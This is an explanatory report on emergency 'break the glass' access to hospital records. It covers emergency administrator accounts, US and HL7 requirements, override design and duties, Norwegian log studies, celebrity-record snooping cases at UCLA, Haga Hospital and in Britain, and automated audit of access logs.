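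Elevation can also cause a lockout. Suppose the hospital makes all its Global Administrators eligible, requires approval for activation and names no approvers. For Entra roles, PIM then defaults to the active Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators as approvers. If nobody is active in either role, nobody can approve an activation request, and the administrators are locked out. ASD's worked example also leaves the approver field blank, which is safe only while someone is active in one of those roles.

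Microsoft therefore advises keeping at least two emergency accounts with the Global Administrator role permanently active, an exception to the rule against standing access. AWS's *Temporary elevated access* also recommends setting up emergency access alongside elevation. An emergency grant without approval, such as the one Emarsys gives its on-call staff, is not a substitute because it depends on the elevation system working.

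An emergency account must not depend on anything that might fail along with the normal accounts. Microsoft recommends a different method of authentication, such as a hardware security key if administrators normally use a phone app. It also recommends exempting all emergency accounts from sign-in policies that could block them. Under an industry benchmark reproduced in Tenable's *1.1.2 (L1) Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined*, at least one emergency account should be exempt from each policy. Exempting only one leaves fewer accounts without the policies' protection, but the organisation then has only that account to rely on if a faulty policy blocks all the others.

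Two permanently active accounts add 336 privilege-hours a week, more than four times the 80 from the forty activations. This is less worrying than it would be if people used the accounts daily, because the keys stay in fireproof safes in separate places, and only a few people can open them. Microsoft recommends changing the safe combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves.

The organisation should also set an alert for every sign-in to these accounts. In Microsoft's example, the threshold is zero and the severity is critical, so a single sign-in notifies the other administrators by email, text message or phone. Alerting on every sign-in is practical because the accounts should be used only in drills and emergencies.

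Microsoft recommends a drill for emergency access accounts at least every 90 days and after any change in IT staff. Someone fetches the key, signs in and performs an administrative task, while colleagues confirm that the alert arrives. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that skips these drills may find out during a real crisis that the credentials have expired or someone has disabled the account.

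After each sign-in, a review team determines whether it was a drill, an emergency or misuse, and checks whether the person did only what was needed. Microsoft allows individual emergency accounts instead of shared ones. Individual accounts make it easier to hold people accountable, but they give the organisation more permanently powerful accounts to protect. A hospital that prefers two shared accounts can keep a signed register at each safe.

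## Building an emergency override for hospital records

A hospital hopes to use its emergency administrator accounts only in drills, but on most nights of the year its clinicians need records that nobody expected them to need.

Suppose a patient recovering from a hip operation becomes breathless at two in the morning. A doctor covering from another ward phones a cardiologist, who wants to see the patient's last heart tracing before giving advice. A radiographer scans the patient's chest, a pharmacist checks the drug chart, and by four o'clock the patient is in intensive care with new nurses. None of these people had any connection with the patient at midnight, and an administrator trying to list them in advance would have had to list most of the hospital. If an ambulance brings in an unconscious stranger, the staff may learn whose record they need only a minute before they need it.

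Røstad (2009) concluded in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules and that clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, repeats Røstad's comparison that designers of railway signalling, nuclear plants and banking systems follow the rule "when in doubt, refuse", whereas health care follows "when in doubt, allow". The health care rule is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

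### What US law and the HL7 standard require

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers electronic health records. Its current text (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*) requires hospitals to have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". It also requires them to record and examine activity in the systems that hold this information, but sets no schedule for examining it.

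The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains the emergency access requirement in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to revise the rule. Its examples of emergencies are system failures: a wrecked electrical system and a failed software update that locks a hospital out of its records. An on-screen override is useless in either case because there is no working screen. A hospital therefore needs a procedure for outages, such as using a read-only copy of key records on separate power, as well as an override for doctors who are denied access while the system is working. The rule doesn't mention the override, but a hospital whose software can block a treating doctor would struggle to meet the requirement without one.

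The rule requires only procedures, so a hospital can write a policy that doesn't help staff who are locked out of a record. The University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* (2017) states that authorised staff can reach records in an emergency and names the officers responsible, but doesn't explain how staff get access. The 2025 proposal would require both written and technical procedures, and a test of the access controls at least every 12 months.

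HHS has not finalized that proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department moved the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027, and the law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. In November 2026, the EHR Association, the trade association for records vendors, still gave July 2027 as the earliest date in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The HIPAA changes finalized in late 2026 belong to a different rule, the Privacy Rule. Hughes's *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (2026) reports that they mainly help patients get and share their own records.

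A hospital may also get an override by buying certified software. The US certification programme for health records has an "emergency access" criterion, which requires software to let an identified set of users reach records in an emergency. ONC, the federal office that runs the programme, proposed removing this criterion in its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026). The final rule cut 14 criteria and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The emergency criterion probably survived, because an investment newsletter, Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), reports that the government kept every privacy and security requirement.

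The most useful text on the design itself comes from Health Level Seven (HL7), a body that writes standards for health software. Under the emergency access function in its model of a records system (HL7, 2025), the system must store the hospital's rules for emergency access, manage that access for individual users, apply time limits, capture a reason, and produce a report for follow-up. Reminding an administrator to review who may use the override is optional.

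A companion function, HL7's *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, specifies the log entry. For each successful override, the system must record the organisation, the system, the triggering event, the date and time, the network address, the rationale and, if known, the user. A hospital should also record the patient and the pages the user opened, which the function doesn't mention but a reviewer needs. The function covers only successful overrides, so a hospital that wants to know whether its warning deters anyone must also log the people who read it and didn't proceed.

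### The override on screen

Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a complete and very short override procedure for the company's platform, where patients and professionals share records. A doctor finds the patient in the organisation's list, clicks "Ask for access" and chooses the option for emergency access for the patient's safety. A message explains that this route is only for emergencies and that the audit trail will log its use. One more click opens the record, and access lasts until the doctor logs out. The organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every such access, and the patient can see who broke the glass.

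Staff soon stop reading a warning they see every day, so it should be short and specific. A message that names the patient and the recipient of the report is harder to click through without thinking than a general notice about confidentiality.

In the Patients Know Best version, the doctor's choice of the emergency option also serves as the reason, so every override has the same one. This is fast, but a privacy officer learns nothing from it. A free-text box allows more detail, but a tired doctor may type only "care" or a full stop. A reasonable compromise is a short list of specific reasons, each with one detail that somebody can check. For example, "a colleague asked for my advice" could require the colleague's name, and "covering another ward" could be compared with the rota. The list also needs an "other" option, because the override exists for situations that nobody foresaw.

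The system can also ask for a password again. *Fact sheet 14*, guidance from the Norwegian health sector's security code, explains that authentication should ensure the log shows who actually had access. On a ward where six people use one computer, the logged-in user may have walked away ten minutes ago. A second check fixes this but takes time, and a long password is a poor choice for staff wearing gloves during a resuscitation. Tapping a staff badge is quicker, though a badge can be borrowed.

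HL7 lists four possible scopes for emergency access, and they differ enormously in what a dishonest user could see.

| Scope | Where it fits | What misuse could expose |
|---|---|---|
| One entry, such as a laboratory result | A specialist answering one question by phone | One document |
| One patient | An unconscious patient in the emergency department | One whole record |
| One login session, several patients | A doctor receiving casualties from a bus crash | Every record the user opens before logging out |
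| The whole site, all users | A disaster, or a failure of the access rules themselves | Every record in the hospital |

By default, an override should open one patient's whole record rather than a single entry, because a doctor looking for the cause of a collapse doesn't know which entry matters. Opening more than one patient's records should need a decision by someone in charge, since after an event like a bus crash there is usually a senior person on duty who can make it once for everybody.

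If emergency access lasts until logout, a doctor who breaks the glass at eight in the morning and stays logged in could still open the record at six in the evening. Automatic logoff helps only if the doctor stops using the computer. HHS points out that in an emergency a user may have no time to log out, and that anything an intruder then does will appear to come from the authorised user. A fixed limit of a few hours for each record avoids most of these problems. Patients Know Best does not add the doctor to the patient's team after an override, which is right for a single emergency. If the doctor takes over the patient's care, somebody should give the doctor ordinary access. Otherwise the doctor will have to use the override every day, and the report will fill with routine entries.

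The report to the privacy officer about an override is most useful when it also includes whether the patient was in the hospital, which ward the user was working on, and whether the user and patient share a surname or an address. If it includes only a name, a time and the reason "patient safety", the officer has to start each inquiry from scratch.

Patients Know Best also emails the patient, if the patient has registered. A patient may recognize that the physiotherapist who opened her record is her ex-husband, which a privacy officer would not know. But the email can do harm if someone else reads it. A woman who went to the emergency department after an assault may share an email account with the man who assaulted her. It is safer to tell her only that there is a new entry in the access log, and to show the hospital and time after she signs in. Before the scheme opens, a hospital should decide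 whether to send letters to patients who never registered or not notify them at all.

### Which records to put behind the glass

A hospital can require users to break the glass for every patient with whom they have no current connection, or only for records it has marked as sensitive, such as those of celebrities, psychiatric patients or its own staff. The second approach produces far fewer prompts, but it lets an employee open a neighbour's unmarked record without one.

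Many hospital employees and their relatives are also patients there, and some hospitals put all of these records behind an override. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, argues against this in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* It points out that HIPAA requires reasonable steps to limit access but no such blanket measure. It also objects that the extra authentication and typing take clinicians away from patients. The AMA would use the override only for employees who request it. It accepts overrides for users outside the health system, and it warns hospitals to check state law and the federal restrictions on records of mental health and addiction treatment.

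The privacy case is that a nurse treated for depression at the hospital where they work may have hundreds of colleagues who can open the record, who know the nurse, and who may one day decide on a promotion. Most snooping cases in the news concern celebrities, but the temptation to look up a colleague is there on every shift. An opt-in scheme protects only employees who know about it and don't mind asking. Asking can feel like announcing that they have something to hide, and an employee who asks after a diagnosis may be too late.

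A hypothetical example illustrates the AMA's concern. Suppose a hospital marks 12,000 records of staff and relatives, and people outside the care team open each one ten times a year for good reasons. At 15 seconds a prompt, clinicians would spend 500 hours a year on 120,000 prompts. If a privacy officer spent two minutes reviewing each, the review would take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If the hospital marked only a tenth as many records, these figures would fall to 50 and 400 hours. Review takes most of the time, so a hospital that adopts the blanket rule without paying for review delays its clinicians for little of the protection.

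The AMA describes the override as a step for people who are not on the patient's care team, but it also complains that the override delays clinicians who are treating the patient. Both can be true only if the care team list is often wrong or updated late. Where the list is accurate, treating clinicians rarely see the prompt, and the objection is much weaker. Until a hospital has fixed its lists, the AMA's opt-in is the better choice, provided that the hospital asks every employee when they join, so that nobody has to request it unprompted.

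### The Norwegian logs

The best-known study of how staff use overrides is *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006), which examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system that relied heavily on exceptions. Each time a clinician went outside the normal rules, the system logged the access with a reason. Røstad and Edsberg counted how often this happened and read the reasons to find out what the clinicians had needed and whether anyone could audit the log for misuse.

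They found the exceptions too frequent and too widespread to count as exceptions. A later review found that the exception route had been used on roughly half of about 100,000 patient records and by 45% of users. This is compatible with the figure that Salim and colleagues quote for eight Norwegian hospitals, where exceptions made up 17% of all accesses. If 17% of openings are exceptions and they fall at random, a record that staff open four times has a 1 − 0.83⁴ chance of at least one exception, or about 53%.

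Røstad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was huge and many of the reasons recorded in it were either standard phrases or uninformative. If a snooper picked a standard phrase, the entry would have looked the same as those of thousands of honest colleagues.

Most of these accesses were probably proper. Their frequency shows that the normal rules fit the work poorly, not that staff were snooping. The informative reasons in the logs gave Røstad and Edsberg starting points for meeting the same needs without an exception. If a hospital finds that physiotherapists break the glass 400 times a month to read new referrals, it can let a referral open the record to the physiotherapist who receives it. The monthly report then has 400 fewer entries, and the rest are easier to read. Nobody gets the rules right at the start, so a hospital should expect to make changes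 like this repeatedly in the first year.

### Access that follows a decision to treat

Norway's official answer to the misfit is *decision-based access*, a rule that gives staff access to a record because of a specific decision about the patient's care. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) quotes the rule as covering "the completed or planned implementation of measures for the medical treatment of the patient".

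For instance, when a hospital accepts a referral for a knee operation, somebody records the decision to operate. The system can then open the patient's record to the surgical team and the anaesthetist, and close it when the treatment ends. Roles still matter, because a porter and a surgeon working on the same operation need different information. But a surgeon's role alone no longer gives access to the records of patients the surgeon isn't treating. This resembles just-in-time elevation, except that the treatment decision replaces the clinician's request.

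The scheme works only if someone records the decision before the clinician needs the record. A clinician who needs to consult a cardiologist at two in the morning will phone one without recording a decision first. Hystad studied how the scheme was working in 2014, 13 years after Norway first required it, by putting several rounds of questions to a panel of clinicians and another of system administrators, and by drawing reports from one hospital trust's records database. The access rules still didn't match the way treatment ran, staff still used exceptions extensively, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs. This is a single master's thesis and small panels can be unrepresentative, but the findings match those of Røstad and Edsberg eight years earlier.

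The panels wanted more training, common rules across hospitals, access that followed the treatment process more closely, and exceptions that were easier to use. Easier exceptions make sense if most are legitimate, though a privacy officer might object. But without better rules, they would add entries to logs that nobody reads.

DIPS, the records system that Hystad studied, separates explicit ("green-light") access from emergency ("blue-light") access. Other hospitals could copy this. A second opinion, for example, is unplanned but not an emergency, and if the system offers only an emergency button, staff learn to press it for everything. Hospitals still need to check both kinds of access when clinicians authorise themselves. Yeng and colleagues report that the Norwegian code requires hospitals to check self-authorised access for abuse and to treat clear misuse as a data breach.

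Røstad's thesis suggests using information the hospital already has as evidence of a treatment relationship. A booking, a rota or a scan request can each show that a clinician is about to treat a patient, with no extra form. For the breathless patient, the scan request could open the record to the radiographer, and the transfer could open it to the intensive care nurses. A rota would probably open it to the covering doctor, so perhaps only the cardiologist would still need to break the glass.

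### Attaching duties to a permission

Once a hospital decides which records staff can open by breaking the glass, someone has to turn that policy into rules that software can apply. *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems* (Ferreira, 2010) presents a model called BTG-RBAC, short for "break the glass" role-based access control. It extends ordinary roles with *obligations*, which are duties that come with a permission, and a variable that records whether someone has broken the glass.

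Let *P*(*r*) be the set of permissions that a role *r* has in the ordinary model. The idea of the extension is easiest to see with a second set, *B*(*r*), of actions that the role may reach by override. Each action in *B*(*r*) has a list of duties and a variable *b*, which starts as false. When a user asks to do something, the system works through four cases:

1. The action is in *P*(*r*). The system allows it.
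2. The action is in *B*(*r*) and *b* is true. The system allows it, because the glass is already broken.
3. The action is in *B*(*r*) and *b* is false. The system refuses, but offers the override. If the user accepts, the system carries out the duties and sets *b* to true.
4. The action is in neither set. The system refuses and offers nothing.

For a ward nurse, reading a record on their own ward would be in *P*. Reading one on another ward would be in *B*, with duties to log the reason and notify the privacy officer. Altering the audit log would be in neither set, so it would be part of the ceiling. The model therefore distinguishes refusals that a person may override from those that nobody may override, which ordinary roles can't do.

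The designer has to decide whether each variable *b* applies to one record, one pair of user and record, or the whole hospital. With one variable per record, the first doctor to break the glass opens the record to everyone in an eligible role, and later readers never see a warning or give a reason. With one per pair, each user is accountable for their own access. One variable for the whole hospital gives HL7's site-wide mode. For ordinary use, one variable per pair is the right choice, even though a team of five treating one patient must then break the glass five times.

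Something must also set *b* back to false. Ferreira's prototype includes a page where a manager does this by hand. This makes a manager look at each case, but if the manager forgets to reset *b*, the emergency access becomes standing access. A timer is more reliable, and the manager can still review the case after the timer expires.

The system cannot always carry out its duties immediately. If the log server is down when a doctor breaks the glass, the system should still open the record, store the log entry on the local machine and send it later, even though a strict reading of the model would keep the record shut. Other duties fall to the user, such as writing a fuller explanation by the end of the shift. Software cannot make anyone write it, but it can send reminders and tell the user's manager if nothing arrives. Withdrawing the override from people who are late with their explanations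 would be a mistake, because it would put their next patients at risk.

Ferreira tested the model in a hospital pilot on patient reports that contained genetic information, which has special protection under Portuguese law. The pilot's tables list 562 reasons that users selected from a list and 184 that they wrote themselves. Designers revising the list should read the written reasons first, since many users had something to say other than the ready-made options.

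## What the celebrity-record cases showed

Most of the exceptions in the Norwegian logs were probably proper, but nobody had checked them one by one. Hospitals and regulators have checked access to a few records this way, mostly those of people in the news. The questions to ask about each case are whether staff used an override or already had access, who noticed, how long that took, whether the log could identify the staff, and what happened to them afterwards.

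### UCLA Medical Center

In 2008, the Los Angeles Times ran articles about staff at UCLA Medical Center prying into the records of the singer Britney Spears, the actress Farrah Fawcett and California's First Lady, Maria Shriver. The state's health department then issued a series of reports on the hospital. It had implicated 127 workers by the fifth report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospital scandal grows*.

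These workers probably didn't have to override anything. *13 more involved in file breach* (Ruth, 2008), a report for UCLA's student newspaper, lists the hospital's planned improvements, including a system that would restrict access further and require a reason for it. The old system therefore seems to have let staff open records without giving a reason. The hospital used a trust-plus-audit model but did very little auditing.

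At least 53 staff who weren't treating Spears, including 14 physicians, looked at her records over two hospital stays. Spears had an alias while she was a patient, but Ruth reports that the hospital dropped it afterwards to keep all her medical information together. After that, anyone who searched for her name could find the record.

One administrative specialist who looked up a singer's records opened the records of 939 patients "without any legitimate reason" between April 2003 and May 2007, according to the state. That is about 19 patients a month, or roughly one per working day, which would not stand out in a job that involves opening records. The hospital had an early warning in 2004, when it gave her written counselling for looking at a colleague's file.

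The audit log showed the wrong person's name because the specialist had used her supervisor's password. Investigators linked her to the records by examining her workstation. Ruth describes 46 of these files that were opened with another employee's user name and password. That employee said she had given her login details to the specialist, and the state confirmed that the files were opened from the specialist's computer. A routine check for accounts being used on another employee's computer might have caught this years earlier, though it would work less well on a ward where six people share a computer.

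Representatives of two celebrities complained to UCLA in October and November 2004, after details of their clients' hospital stays appeared in the national press. One representative had heard that the information came from an "inside source at the hospital". Another employee opened the same client's records in May and November 2005, but UCLA did not suspend the employee until July 2008.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Fawcett set up a sting to prove to UCLA that an employee was leaking news of her cancer to the *National Enquirer*. Such a test usually involves giving one suspect a piece of news that nobody else has and seeing whether it gets out. It depends on the leaked news being published, so it can't help a patient whose neighbour reads her record out of curiosity and may never repeat what he read.

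A federal grand jury indicted the specialist in April 2008 on a charge of obtaining health information for commercial advantage. Fawcett and her lawyers alleged that the specialist had leaked information to the *Enquirer* and other tabloids. The specialist told the Los Angeles Times that she had only been nosy and had leaked nothing.

#### The crackdown and the discipline

In mid-April 2008, after UCLA had warned its employees that it was cracking down on snooping, two nurses and an emergency room technician opened the records of another well-known patient. UCLA fired one of the nurses and gave the other two employees warnings. Three people out of a large staff is weak evidence that the earlier warning failed, since nobody knows how many would have looked without it. A controlled trial of emailed warnings at another hospital provides better evidence. ProPublica reports that the state fined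 UCLA $95,000 in 2010 over later, similar breaches connected with Michael Jackson's death.

Doctors at UCLA were penalised less severely than other staff. *Doctors got off lighter in UCLA snooping case* (Dissent, 2008), a blog post, reproduces figures that UCLA gave the Los Angeles Times about the 53 people who had opened Spears's records, 14 of them physicians. Eighteen staff who were not doctors resigned, retired or lost their jobs, and no physician did. If those departures had been spread at random among the 53, the chance that no physician would have left was about one in a thousand. The physicians may have looked less often or had better excuses, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But a nurse at UCLA could reasonably have concluded that the rule was enforced mainly against staff who weren't doctors.

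Late discovery also weakened the penalties. The state's fifth report identified 59 more employees who had looked at records between January 2004 and June 2006. Thirty-five of them had left UCLA before anyone could discipline them. Of the 24 who still worked there, the hospital proposed to fire seven, suspend six and warn eight, and it was still investigating three.

The federal government settled with UCLA in July 2011, after complaints on behalf of two celebrity patients. The agreement, HHS (2011), sets the sum at $865,500, which news reports often round to $865,000. It says that "numerous" workers examined one patient's record without good reason between 31 January and 2 February 2008, so most of the harm to that patient was done within three days. It also describes years of missing or undocumented privacy training, inadequate security, and a failure to punish snoopers or to document their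 punishment. UCLA did not admit liability but, according to HHS, agreed to train its staff regularly, sanction offenders, and have an independent monitor check its progress for three years.

One former employee went to prison for illegally reading medical records, mostly those of celebrities and other prominent patients. ProPublica reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts in January 2010 and received a four-month sentence.

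### Haga Hospital

UCLA seems to have had no override, but Haga Hospital in The Hague did. In January 2018 it admitted Samantha de Jong, a reality television star known in the Netherlands as Barbie. The hospital's internal inquiry found that 197 employees had opened her record, 100 of them without cause. It later corrected the 100 to 85, the figure given in *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), the investigation report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

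Even after the correction, 43% of the people who opened the record had no legitimate reason to. The other 112 did, which shows how many people one hospital stay can involve. In the earlier example of a celebrity's record, the override was better than a bar only if fewer than 33% of openings were improper. Barring the record at Haga would have shut out the 112 as well, so the higher percentage there does not show that Haga should have barred it. But if the care team has ordinary access, most of the people who meet the override for a patient like de Jong will be snoopers, and a hospital could reasonably ask them to get a senior colleague's approval, except in an emergency.

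#### Did the 85 use the emergency button?

Haga's system limited staff to the records of patients connected with their own department or specialty. Staff who searched for any other patient saw a warning and had to give a reason before going further. The regulator describes this emergency button in some detail but does not establish whether the 85 used it.

Some of the 85 employees probably clicked through the emergency warning, while others probably never saw one. After the incident, Haga's internal inquiry recommended a sharper warning on the button, which suggests that staff had been clicking through the old one. The hospital also found in April 2018 that many employees' ordinary permissions were too broad, which may have let some of the 85 in without a warning. According to a comment on SmartHealth, a Dutch trade site, staff in some hospitals dismiss the emergency warning as easily as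 a cookie notice, though this isn't evidence about the 85.

If most of the 85 used the break-the-glass override, then a warning, a required typed reason and a log entry under their own names did not stop them. If most got in through ordinary permissions, the case is mainly evidence of excess permissions that nobody had cut back, and designers can learn little from it about overrides.

#### Logs that nobody read

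Haga's log recorded the employee, date and time of every access, whether or not the employee had used the button. The regulator was satisfied with the log and with the hospital's staff training.

But hardly anyone looked at the log. Haga's policy was to check one randomly chosen patient record every two months. Even if the sample had come only from the hospital's about 28,500 admissions in 2017, an admitted patient would have had roughly a 1 in 4,750 chance of a check in a given year. Between January and October 2018 the hospital initiated only one check, of de Jong's record, because so many people had opened it. It made six more at the request of patients or staff and found nothing wrong.

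Haga told the regulator that the checks were very laborious because someone had to go through the log line by line and decide whether each user belonged to the patient's care team. The hospital estimated that a full check would take 16 to 24 hours per record, since the first stages took about eight hours and made up a third to a half of the work. Haga also said that dealing with the de Jong affair had left it no time for the routine checks. The regulator accepted neither excuse. The decision that imposed the fine, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), held that six records a year was plainly too few for a hospital of that size. The regulator approved Haga's new plan to check every use of the emergency button weekly, but insisted that the hospital also look for misuse by people who had never needed the button.

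The hospital noticed the snooping itself, early in 2018, and reported it to the regulator on 4 April. According to a question in the Dutch parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official gazette, Haga made the report only after the television programme *EenVandaag* had asked for an explanation.

The fine was €460,000. The regulator started from a standard €310,000, then added €75,000 because the violation was serious and continuing, and another €75,000 for negligence. It also threatened a penalty of €100,000 for every two weeks of delay beyond the start of October 2019, up to €300,000. Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital* records that the fine fell to €350,000 after a court ruling in 2021.

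Haga was fined for its lack of log checks and for letting staff sign in with only a user name and password, without the staff card as a second proof of identity. The fine was not for the snooping itself. SmartHealth's commentary treats the sign-in failing as a side issue, since the 85 snoopers were real employees using their own accounts. That is true of this case, but at UCLA a snooper used her supervisor's password, so her activity appeared under the supervisor's name.

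Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that Haga said it would instantly dismiss anyone caught snooping in future. It also promised more spot checks, a compulsory privacy course, an extra warning when staff open a record, and a way for patients to shield their data.

### Three British cases

In 2024, a healthcare worker offered to sell information from the records of the Princess of Wales, who had undergone abdominal surgery at the London Clinic, a private hospital. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, opened a criminal investigation and closed it in June 2026 with a formal caution (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*). The worker had already left the profession. The ICO also reviewed the hospital's conduct and decided that any failings were too small to justify action.

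The caution took about two years and was mild for someone who tried to make money from a patient's records, though the ICO called it "appropriate and proportionate". The UCLA employee who went to prison had been convicted only of reading records. The cases fell under different laws in different countries, but such different outcomes give staff little idea of what to expect.

In the other two cases, many people were involved and no sale has been reported. According to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026), 11 staff lost their jobs and 14 received warnings for opening records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks. At a hospital in Cambridgeshire, about 40 staff opened a seriously injured child's records without proper justification, and an investigation followed. Neither the Nottingham victims nor the child was famous before being hurt.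 A hospital that requires an override only for celebrities' records would have left theirs unprotected, so it needs a quick way to add a patient on the day a story breaks.

The table sets the five cases side by side. A dash marks a point that Muncaster and SC Media do not cover.

| Case | How staff got in | Who noticed | How long it took | Could the log identify them? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
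| UCLA | Apparently open access | Patients and their representatives, reporters, state inspectors | Years, for many of the staff | Not when they used a colleague's password | Dismissals, suspensions, an indictment and a prison sentence; $865,500 |
| Haga | Broad permissions, the emergency button or both | The hospital, because so many people had opened one record | Two to three months at most | Yes | A fine of €460,000, later €350,000; instant dismissal for future cases |
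| London Clinic | – | – | – | – | A caution after about two years |
| Nottingham | – | – | – | Apparently, as the employer disciplined 25 people | 11 dismissals, 14 warnings |
| Cambridgeshire | – | – | – | Apparently, for about 40 people | An investigation |

### Over 300 reports and 16 prosecutions

On 12 November 2026, the ICO's chief executive wrote to more than 200 senior leaders in the British health service and asked each for a personal assurance that their safeguards against snooping worked. Leaders who had not reviewed those safeguards in the past six months had three months to do so. According to the ICO's announcement, *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), health organisations had sent it over 300 reports of unauthorised access so far that year, and it had prosecuted 16 healthcare staff for such offences in the past decade.

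Dividing the 16 prosecutions by a decade's worth of reports is the wrong way to estimate the share of reports that end in court, for several reasons. That calculation gives about 0.4%, since 300 reports between January and mid-October is about 380 a year, or 3,800 in a decade.

The two figures cover different periods, and the ICO doesn't say how many reports it received in earlier years. If hospitals have only recently begun to report snooping, the total for the decade could be far below 3,800. An organisation's report may also concern one employee or many, whereas a prosecution concerns one person. The figure of 300 excludes reports that the ICO had yet to assess. The London Clinic case took about two years to reach a caution, so hardly any of the people in this year's reports could have been in court by November.

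To calculate a real rate, someone would have to follow one set of reports to the end. HHS's figures for American privacy complaints come closer to this, because each figure counts a subset of the complaints in the one before. ProPublica reports that between 2003 and 2011 the department received 61,333 complaints, investigated 20,877 of them and obtained corrective action in 13,745, or 22% of the total. Only a handful led to a fine or settlement. These complaints cover every kind of privacy violation, so they don't give a rate for snooping either.

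The British figures, sixteen prosecutions in ten years, do support the weaker conclusion that very few healthcare workers have ever had a colleague prosecuted for snooping. Dismissal is a more realistic threat, since 11 people in Nottingham were dismissed for it.

### Lessons for a designer

An override is of little use unless someone reads the log. UCLA apparently had no override and Haga had one, yet both hospitals let dozens of staff look at a famous patient's record. Neither was checking its log systematically. Haga met the Dutch standard for logging and access rules, so an inspector who examined only those would have passed it.

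The two hospitals also faced different kinds of snooping, which call for different checks. An unusual number of people opened de Jong's record, which a hospital can detect by counting the readers of each record. Few of the many records the UCLA specialist opened would have stood out on that count. To find her, the hospital needed to compare the records she opened with her assigned work, or check which accounts were being used at which desks.

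Fast detection helps the hospital penalize snoopers more than it helps the patient, whose record they have already read. A hospital that finds snoopers within weeks can still discipline them, but most of the 59 employees in the state's fifth report had already left their jobs.

The cases also involve two motives, curiosity and money. The warning on an override mainly deters people who are curious. The worker in the London Clinic case hoped to sell the record, and a hospital needs a restriction to guard against someone like that, such as an alias that stays in place after the patient leaves or a second person's approval.

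### Why famous patients are a poor sample

These cases don't show how common snooping is. More people want to look at a famous patient's record than at an ordinary one, so a figure like Haga's 43% is probably much too high for patients in general. But famous patients' records also get more scrutiny, because reporters ask questions, lawyers complain, and privacy officers think to check. When staff snoop on an ordinary patient, the hospital may never find out.

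Suppose a hospital has 100 famous patients and 99,900 ordinary ones. Staff snoop on half the famous patients, and half of those cases are discovered. The table compares two possibilities for the ordinary patients.

| | Famous patients | Ordinary patients, if snooping is common | Ordinary patients, if snooping is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 100 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Share whom staff snoop on | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
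| Victims | 50 | 999 | 100 |
| Share of cases that come to light | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| Known cases | 25 | 10 | 10 |

In both versions, the public would hear of 25 famous victims and 10 ordinary ones, even though the true number of ordinary victims is ten times higher in one version than in the other. Most of the known victims would be famous, although most of the actual victims are ordinary people. Collecting more celebrity cases would not help show which version is correct.

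There is some evidence that ordinary patients are at risk too. When the state looked at everything the UCLA specialist had opened, instead of starting from one celebrity, the number of her victims rose from about 60 to 939, and most of them were probably not famous. Even the first 60 or so included some hospital employees. The Dutch regulator fined another hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, €440,000 after a tip from a worried citizen, press reports and two breach reports from the hospital itself. Another Computable article reports that the staff involved included students with part-time jobs there. But the regulator looked at OLVG only after complaints or reports of a breach, so this case also comes from a selected sample.

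The six other records that Haga checked in 2018 showed no snooping, which is slightly reassuring. But with so few records, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no snooping even if staff had snooped on 39% of such patients. The records were also not a random sample, because patients or employees had asked for the checks.

The totals also depend on how thoroughly hospitals check for snooping. When the state asked UCLA to recheck the 61 records then linked to the specialist, the hospital found 13 more people who had looked at Spears's. The count of workers involved then nearly doubled in the fifth report. The ICO's 300 reports have the same weakness, because a hospital can report only the snooping it finds. A hospital that starts checking its logs every week will probably send the ICO more reports than one that never checks, so ranking hospitals by number of reports would make the more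 careful one look worse.

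## Reviewing accesses after the fact and acting on what is found

Much of the laborious checking that Haga complained of consists of looking things up, and a hospital's own databases hold most of the answers.

### Links between the user and the patient

A reviewer judges a log entry by looking for evidence of a treatment relationship, such as an appointment, a scan request, a prescription or a shared ward. The same evidence could have been used to grant access in advance. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) automated this search in *Explanation-Based Auditing*. Their *explanation template* is a database query that follows a path from the patient in the log entry, through other tables, to the user who opened the record. For example, an appointment explains why Dr Dave opened Alice's record only if it was between the two of them, because the path has to lead from Alice to Dr Dave.

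They tried this on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 users accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. They wrote templates for four links: an appointment with the user, a visit with the user, a document the user had written, and an earlier access by the same user to the same record. Together the templates explained 90% of accesses.

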